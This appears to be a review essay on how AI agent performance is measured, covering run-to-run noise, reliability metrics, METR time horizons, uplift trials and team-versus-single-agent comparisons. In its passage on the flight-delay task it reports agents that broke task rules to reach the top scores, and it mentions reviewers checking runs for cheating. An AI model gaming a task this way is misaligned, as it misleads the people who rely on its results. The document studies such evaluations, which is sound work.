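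Repeated runs diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first difference came at a median of token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two Qwen3-32B runs at temperature 0 on a task that involved adding a method to Django, a Python web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run's reasoning turned to searching for a class and the other's to checking the source code. One run looked inside a single file and later inserted the method in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

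This example shows how a trivial difference can grow, but it doesn't show that this usually happens. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%, so about 73% of tasks either passed all five runs or failed all five. Most early differences in wording evidently don't change the result. All three models also perform well below the current best, and a stronger model would have fewer borderline tasks on this benchmark.

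### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents each have a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in that experiment, and one scores 3 points higher. With one run each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so two identical agents would differ by at least 3 points about one time in six. If each score is the average of ten runs, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.67 points, and identical agents would differ by at least 3 points in fewer than one in 100,000 comparisons.

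The same reasoning gives the number of runs each agent needs:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / gap)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. On a 500-task benchmark, 36 runs of two agents means 36,000 trajectories, which few teams can afford. Many published improvements are about this size and come from single runs.

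A score on a single task is noisier still, because there are no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the chance that the improved program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They tested three agents on two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. After they excluded runs that broke the task's rules, the highest and lowest average scores among the pairings differed by 0.0095, less than the median standard deviation within a pairing, which was 0.0107. When they compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

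Yet three attempts were plenty for finding a better program. A team that runs the agent three times, rejects any program that breaks the rules and keeps the best of the rest gains 0.0081 at the median, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst pairings. The rejection step is essential because ten of the 312 runs used data in ways the task forbade, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A team that simply kept the top score would have been especially likely to pick a rule-breaker. Any use of pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise a real success, and here the score alone was not enough to do that.

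Noise of this kind does not necessarily scramble a whole leaderboard. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, had agents speed up 32 scientific programs and scored the share of running time they saved. Eight agents tried every task three times on the benchmark's first version. Their overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same three agents came first, second and last in every round. Between any two rounds, only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order. (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was between 0.79 and 0.86.)

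The ranking held up because the agents' average scores were far apart, ranging from 11.8 to 35.8. Only agents with similar scores swapped places. On a later version with 16 agents and one run per task, Liu and colleagues could distinguish only 64 of the 120 pairs, and below the top two they could not distinguish any agent from the one ranked next to it. Even that count accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

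They also rescored the same finished programs to measure noise from the grader. An agent's average changed by about 1.5 points, and 10 of 173 programs switched between correct and incorrect. On many tasks the grader draws new test inputs each time, and some of the programs that switched had numerical errors close to the permitted limit. Repeating the whole run gave standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points for the two agents they tested this way. A single-run ranking on this benchmark is therefore good evidence when agents are 20 points apart, but poor evidence when they are 3 points apart.

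### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeated runs under identical conditions measure only one part of an agent's reliability. They don't test how it handles an unusually phrased request or a database outage. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) derived four dimensions of reliability from the definitions used in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Each of their measures runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

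| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
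| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | 1 − (rate of violations × their average severity) |

Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar actions, in a similar order and at a similar cost. Robustness is the average of three ratios, which cover faults such as tool timeouts, changes in the format of the data or tools, and reworded instructions. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one.

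The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, and recommend treating it as a separate condition that the agent has to meet. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of runs, for example, gets a misleadingly high safety score of 0.99.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general-assistant problems from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Each model tried every task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and a 20% chance of faults. The models rated their own confidence after each task, and a language model checked for violations.

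Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But they still often solved a task on one run and failed it on another, and some were sensitive to harmless rewording even though they coped well with broken tools. On GAIA, the newest models were no better than older ones at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

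### Consistent failure and the meaning of the trend

An agent that fails a task every time has p = 0, so (2p − 1)² is 1, the same as for an agent that always succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time gets the lowest value, 0. This follows from the aim of measuring reliability separately from ability, and it makes some sense because a company can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails but can't plan around one that might fail anywhere. The formula is prediction noise in another form, since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). The coin-flipping agent with 500 tasks would score 0, and the agent with a fixed set of successes would score 1.

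It follows that nobody should use the consistency score without the accuracy. An agent that always failed, and always reported zero confidence, would have perfect outcome consistency and perfect predictability. (Its robustness would be zero divided by zero.)

The same property complicates the comparison between accuracy and reliability over time. If a new model raises the success rate on every task from 0 to 50%, outcome consistency drops from 1 to 0 despite the large gain in accuracy. A further rise to 75% brings consistency back up only to 0.25. Part of reliability's lag behind accuracy may therefore come from the formula. Fault and format robustness also had little room to rise, because they were already near their maximum for most models. The separate findings, such as the inconsistent results on repeated runs, are more convincing than the difference between the two trends.

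The consistency score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but with five runs per task it will often get four or five matching results by luck, and its average score will be 0.2. All 15 models had five runs, so this doesn't make the comparison among them meaningless, but a study with ten runs would report lower scores for the same agents.

Two agents with equal but imperfect accuracy can differ greatly in whether they fail on the same tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy is consistent by definition, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that designers keep making the tasks harder.

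### When variety is useful

A more serious objection is that people sometimes want an agent to vary. Someone using an agent to brainstorm does not want the same five ideas every time. Even when the result has to be the same, the steps taken to reach it may not matter. Suppose an airline agent looks up the customer, then the flights, then makes the booking, and on the next run looks up the flights before the customer. Both runs use the same actions equally often, so the measure that compares action frequencies gives 1. The measure for order counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here, two of the three steps must change, so it gives 0.33. The average of the two measures is 0.67, although both bookings are correct.

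Rabanser and colleagues accept the point and suggest leaving route consistency out where variety is useful. They defend it for jobs where somebody has to audit the agent's actions, because a reviewer can check a familiar sequence faster. In the airline example, the different order lowers the overall reliability score by only about 0.04, so including route consistency rarely decides a comparison. But including it by default seems wrong for most tasks with a clear result, and testers would do better to add it when they can say who needs the route to stay the same.

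Suppressing variety can also reduce an agent's success rate. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview lost a third or more of its successes at temperature 0. A developer who optimised for repeatable behaviour might have chosen that setting and ended up with a worse agent whose scores varied just as much. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature 0 wherever a model allowed it, but note that this may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform best.

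### Weights or minimum standards

Weighting the three dimensions equally gives their individual measures unequal weights. Predictability has only one measure, the agent's rating of its own confidence, which makes up a third of the total. Consistency has three parts, so getting the same outcome on repeated runs makes up a ninth. The confidence rating therefore counts three times as much as whether the agent succeeds repeatedly, which is hard to justify for an agent whose users never see it.

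The weights can also decide which agent wins. Imagine two agents:

| Agent | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability | Equal weights | Consistency doubled | Predictability doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Y | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

X and Y tie under equal weights, and either can lead if one dimension is given double weight. A company that has a person review every result might prefer X, because the reviewer can use its confidence to decide where to look, while a company that lets the agent act alone might prefer Y. Rabanser and colleagues allow for this and advise users to look at the individual measures that matter to them.

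*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) draws on their measures but keeps them separate. Testers set a minimum for each before the runs begin, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Somebody still has to choose the minimums, but a bank can more easily debate whether 95% compliance is enough than whether a measure should count for one third of a combined score. This approach also fits the argument in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence for that exact configuration. A general reliability score doesn't include any of these.

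Minimum standards do not remove the statistical problem, which is worst for the rarest and most harmful failures. If an agent attempts 26 airline tasks five times each and none of the 130 runs contains a serious violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence, or higher if runs of the same task tend to go wrong together. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent runs without a violation.

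## Measuring performance on long tasks

A success rate doesn't measure how hard the tasks were. The best agents score about 80% on both τ-bench's airline tasks and SWE-bench Pro, although repairing a large program is harder than rebooking a flight. METR, the organisation that had maintainers review agents' code, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

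An agent with a two-hour time horizon does not necessarily work alone for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a financial program by writing code for graphics chips takes eight hours. The longest take around 30 hours.

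METR first pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. These timed attempts are called *human baselines*, and the original study used more than 800 of them, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. If a third person gives up after six hours, that attempt isn't counted.

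Agents then attempt the same tasks, currently six times each, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time t doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right side zero. Tasks from large families, such as crosswords of different sizes, get less weight so that they don't dominate the fit.

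By this method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

The 50% is an average over tasks, and success rates vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it fails at a particular two-hour task, the user therefore can't assume that a second attempt will succeed.

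### How much the curve matters

Few people would give an agent a task it had only a 50% chance of completing, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and β is 0.6, so that each halving of the task length adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success. The log-odds are 0 at a 50% chance and ln 4, or 1.39, at an 80% chance. Going from one to the other takes 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings, so the 80% horizon is 10 / 2^2.3, or about 2 hours. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% ones.

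The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

With h at 10 hours, p reaches 80% at 3.2 hours instead of 2. The two models agree at 10 hours by construction and diverge on either side:

| Human time | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
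|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% | 93% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 87% |
| 5 hours | 65% | 71% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 23% | 6% |

The estimates differ more at high reliability. The 99% horizon would be about 3 minutes under the logistic curve and 9 minutes under a constant failure rate. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

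Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on, as quoted in Zhao (2026), *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Another analysis that Zhao cites fitted the formula p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), where κ = 1 gives a constant failure rate and a lower κ gives a declining one. The fitted κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, which would make the 80% horizon in the example between 1.5 and 2.8 hours.

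Zhao's main point is that these curves cannot show how the failure rate changes within a task. For example, an agent with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest would complete about 75% of one-hour tasks and 47% of eight-hour tasks. If every task had the same failure rate, an agent that completed 75% of one-hour tasks would complete only about 10% of eight-hour tasks. The mixture gives a higher figure because the agent still completes nearly all the tasks of the second kind. The failure rate therefore seems to fall with task length, although it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that a logistic curve is compatible with a constant failure rate within each task whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is in this example. Such a curve is also compatible with a failure rate that rises during the task.

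Repeated runs give more information about whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, the length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon, however much the tasks differ. An analysis of METR's data cited by Zhao found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this points to a failure rate that rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion.

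But that inference assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments on artificial tasks with two open models. Asking the models for twice as many steps lowered their accuracy on the same opening steps every time. The effect may not hold for METR's tasks, but METR's data alone can't show whether it does. The horizon is better evidence about which tasks an agent is likely to complete than about when it will go wrong.

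### Running out of long tasks

The 50% point on the curve can only be estimated well if there are enough tasks on both sides of it. As agents improved, METR ran short of tasks that were too hard for them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had usable human completion times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest.

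The new suite also changed the results for old models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. These changes were mostly within the original margins of error, and METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR had no strict rule for which tasks belonged in the suite, so the measured speed of progress depended partly on which tasks were ready.

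Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12 hours literally. The test suite had only 19 software-engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and many of those lengths were guesses. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. With so few failures on the longest tasks, the results on a handful of tasks could change the estimate a lot. The upper limit of 66 hours was more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depended entirely on extending the fitted curve past the data.

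In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Longer tasks could address this, but each one is expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

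### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

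METR also added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, models had to design new AI evaluations in one task. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

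The full title of the update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that there are too few tasks the best models fail. Human completion times are also useful only if people can finish the tasks, and fewer people finish longer ones. For open-ended work, experts have to judge the results and may disagree, as the maintainers did about which code to merge. The same model can have a 27-hour horizon and produce an evaluation design that is rejected, and no single curve combines these results.

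### Tidy tasks and human samples

METR's tasks have clear instructions, need little background knowledge and usually come with a program that grades the result. Most paid work is less tidy. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. At a given length, models did worse on the messier tasks. But their performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

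That reply supports the trend in horizon growth more than the horizon lengths themselves. If messy work always shortens the horizon by a factor of ten, the doubling time stays the same, but an agent with a 20-hour horizon on METR's tasks has only a two-hour horizon on messy office work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

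The human times are another weak point. METR typically had about four people attempt each task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that METR had too few valid successes for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Ignoring failed attempts also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to give up.

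ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how much this matters. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every human time were double its true value, every model's horizon would be doubled too, and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of such an error, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people.

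METR's time estimates depend even more on who is timed than on how many people are. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software on a small set of real problems, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, though someone who knows the project might need a few minutes.

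### Targeted training and the scale of difficulty

AI developers can train their models on tasks similar to METR's. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which makes it harder for models to memorise solutions, but developers can still write similar ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines several measures of progress and finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, where a program can check answers and training can automatically reward correct ones.

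The scores still reflect real skill after such training. An agent that has learned to repair programs can repair them, and many customers will pay for that. The trend becomes misleading when people apply it to work whose success is harder to check. The weak results on METR's judgement tasks are a reason for caution, though those tasks cover only a few kinds of work.

A more basic objection is that human time may be a poor measure of difficulty for an AI. A task can take a person all day because it involves a lot of typing, or because it requires one hard insight. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each METR task was for 26 AI models and compared this with the time it took humans. The two were closely related overall, but difficulty hardly changed between tasks that took humans 2 minutes and tasks that took 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier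 than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

The correction mostly affects older models, whose horizons were 2 to 15 minutes. But nobody knows whether another flat or steep stretch lies beyond the current tasks. Human time also predicts AI success less well in some other domains. On video-understanding tasks, METR found only a low correlation between the two.

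Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not show how much more capable one model is than another. Moving from 5 hours to 12 is a larger gain in hours than all earlier models made together, but on a logarithmic scale it equals a move from 5 minutes to 12. Critics argue that neither scale measures capability itself, just as a student who scores 80 in a history exam does not know twice as much as one who scores 40.

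Nguyen and Fithian offer a partial defence. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it back into human time, and after rescaling, the results almost matched METR's graph. The steady upward trend therefore does not depend on using hours as the unit. It still depends on a logistic model of how ability determines success, so the critics are right that equal steps on the graph may not be equal gains in capability. A horizon remains useful for ranking models and for estimating which of METR's tasks they can do.

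Very long tasks are also hard to measure because people rarely do them as one piece of work. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, since different people could solve them at the same time. Cotra points out that month-long software projects can often be split up too. If agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces, a team of them might make progress on projects of any size, and longer horizons would mean little. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person.

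### Delegated work inside AI companies

The most direct test of a horizon is whether agents can finish the jobs people give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI looks at research tasks that its staff gave its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

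These figures suggest a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is even larger at 80% success. Naam finds that an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times too long compared with OpenAI's data, which implies that the company's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

The 26.7 hours, however, comes from converting models' scores on a general index of capabilities into time horizons, not from a METR measurement. METR's 27 hours is the horizon at 50% success. If the usual ratio of five between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the 80% horizon is a little over 5 hours, which is still about 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

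Much of the remaining gap could come from how well the people being compared know the code. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people who know its code, while METR times newcomers. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, a three-hour job at OpenAI would take 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale, and the gap at 50% success would disappear. At 80%, OpenAI's 12 minutes would become 1 to 3.6 hours, which is closer to METR's figure but still below it. The 5-to-18 range comes from a small experiment on METR's own software, so this is only a possible explanation. Either way, OpenAI's figure is more relevant to a company deciding what to delegate, because its staff already know the code.

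OpenAI's data have the advantage of covering real work with its usual ambiguities. But staff choose which tasks to delegate, so the delegated tasks may differ a lot from the company's research as a whole. If staff avoid tasks that agents are bad at, the success rate will overstate how much of their work agents could do. Staff also probably change their choices as agents improve, and if they start handing over harder problems, the success rate will understate the progress.

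Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test that reduces this problem by choosing the tasks in advance. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate its jobs. It concluded "not yet". Eleven tasks from one organisation are too few to estimate a horizon, but they include kinds of work that METR's main suite leaves out.

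### Whether agents make people faster

An agent can be useful without finishing a job alone, and one that often finishes jobs can still waste its user's time. METR has studied how AI affects the time developers take, using trials that randomly decide whether a developer may use AI on each task. If the two groups of tasks are otherwise alike, a difference in completion time shows the effect of the AI.

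METR's first trial found that early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers, at a time when the best models had horizons of almost an hour. The two results are compatible because the trial measured how much models helped experts on familiar code, while the horizon measures models' unaided success on unfamiliar problems. If the same 5-to-18-fold difference applies, a task that takes a contractor an hour might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes, and writing instructions and checking the result could easily take longer than that.

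METR repeated the study with newer models and reported the results in *Progress Report* (2026). The data suggested that AI now made developers materially faster, but METR no longer considers the design reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. This left the tasks where AI helped less, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than measured.

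Developers had also started running several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. Suppose a developer could write each of three features by hand in an hour. With AI, the developer starts all three together and finishes them two hours later. Each task appears to take twice as long, although the batch takes two hours instead of three.

METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem of people withholding tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same problem, speeding up a model training script. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

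This comparison uses a fixed task and counts only active human time, so the choice of tasks and the use of parallel agents can't distort it in the same way. But it covers a single optimisation problem, a kind of work models already do well. It also compares two models with each other, so it can't show how much either one speeds up work compared with using no AI. The companies have evidence about research as a whole, but outsiders see little of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

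## Comparing a team of agents with a single agent

Cotra's idea that teams of agents could take on very long projects depends on what a team can do beyond a single agent. Coordination helps if a team scores higher than the best single agent with the same model, tools and budget. The result may depend on whether the budget is set in money, tokens or time. Three agents that search for flights in parallel might finish in half the time but use twice the tokens, so the team would do better under a time limit and worse under a token limit.

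### Extra attempts and teamwork

Suppose a single agent has a 40% chance of solving each task in a benchmark. If three such agents work independently and a perfect checker picks out any right answer, they would score 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, without communicating. A score of 70% from a three-agent team that discusses its work therefore doesn't show that the discussion helped, even though it is much higher than the single agent's score.

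The 78% depends on two assumptions. One is a perfect checker, which few tasks have. Suppose instead that the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and that the tester takes the first accepted answer, or a random one if the checker rejects all three. The three separate agents would then score about 66%, and the team's 70% would be a small gain.

The other assumption is that the agent has the same 40% chance of solving every task. If it instead always solves the same 40% of tasks and fails the rest, extra attempts add nothing, and a team that scores 70% has solved tasks that the single agent could not solve by repeated attempts. The tester can measure how much extra attempts help by running the single agent three times on each task and choosing among the answers with the team's own checker.

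Many published comparisons leave this step out. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) cites several studies in which elaborate methods lost their advantage once simpler ones got the same budget. It also cites Anthropic's view that much of the apparent advantage of multi-agent systems comes from extra computation.

### Where teams gained and lost

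The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations in total. Every system had the same tools and task prompts. The teams differed in who could talk to whom:

- In an *independent* team, three agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs together, with no vote or comparison.
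- In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator divides the work among three agents and reviews it over up to five rounds.
- In a *decentralised* team, three agents debate for three rounds.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message one another.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
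| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

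In relative terms, the results ranged from a gain of 80.8% on Finance Agent to a loss of 70.0% on PlanCraft. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

The trajectories suggest why the two extremes differ. Answering a question about a merger requires news, company filings and an assessment of the business, and three agents can research these at the same time. A single agent worked through them one at a time and covered each thinly. In PlanCraft, an agent making a diorite wall looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were pointless, because the lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory.

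Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table loosely fits this rule, with Workbench as an exception. The statistical support is weaker than the study's summary suggests. The rule is represented by an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis allows for the data coming from only six benchmarks.

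Chance could also produce part of the pattern. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each system attempted only 20 tasks, so its score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If a single agent scores high by luck, its teams will tend to look worse by comparison.

The formula Kim and colleagues fitted to their results picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. It did less well on three newer models tested on BrowseComp-Plus, where it chose the hybrid team every time and the hybrid team never came first. The best team beat the single agent with all three models, by 3 points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 points with both Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. But picking the best of four teams after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit of a team.

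### How well the budgets matched

Kim and colleagues state that every system used the same number of reasoning tokens, an average of 4,800 per trial. Their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. Centralised teams and single agents succeeded about equally often (46.3% and 46.6%), yet the single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token, which would require the centralised teams to have used about three times as many tokens.

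The step limits also seem to have differed. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three agents debating for three rounds, with three steps each per round, could take 27. The single agent may therefore have covered the merger thinly partly because it had too few steps. Giving it 27 would be a simple test.

This weakens the evidence for the gains more than the evidence for the losses. Extra computation could explain some of the 28-point improvement on Finance Agent, but it can hardly explain why teams did so much worse on PlanCraft.

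### How errors spread

The study's best-known figure is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues estimated this amplification from the tokens in the trajectories, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The 17.2 figure doesn't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already fails more than half its tasks.

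They also report the ratio of the failure rates themselves, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. For independent teams, the overall averages give a ratio of 63.0% to 53.4%, or 1.18. The token-based measure also had no significant effect on performance once the analysis included the teams' other features.

The counts of particular errors are more informative. Single agents left out something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. Centralised teams did so in only 8.3%, because the orchestrator combined the agents' results, while independent teams remained within the single-agent range at 24.1%. Teams also made errors that a single agent can't, such as misreading a message or doing conflicting work. These errors affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have the most complicated communication rules.

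Independent teams did badly partly because Kim and colleagues joined the three answers together without choosing between them, which gives up the main benefit of having three. These results are therefore weak evidence about the usual alternative to a team, which is to run one agent several times and select the best answer.

### Equal limits on thinking

Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more directly, by capping the total number of tokens a system could spend on reasoning. They used questions that require several linked facts, from two benchmarks named FRAMES and MuSiQue, and tested four models. In their sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, a series of agents works through them, and another agent writes the answer. In the debate team, two agents answer separately and criticise each other's answers before a third decides. These are the average accuracies:

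| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
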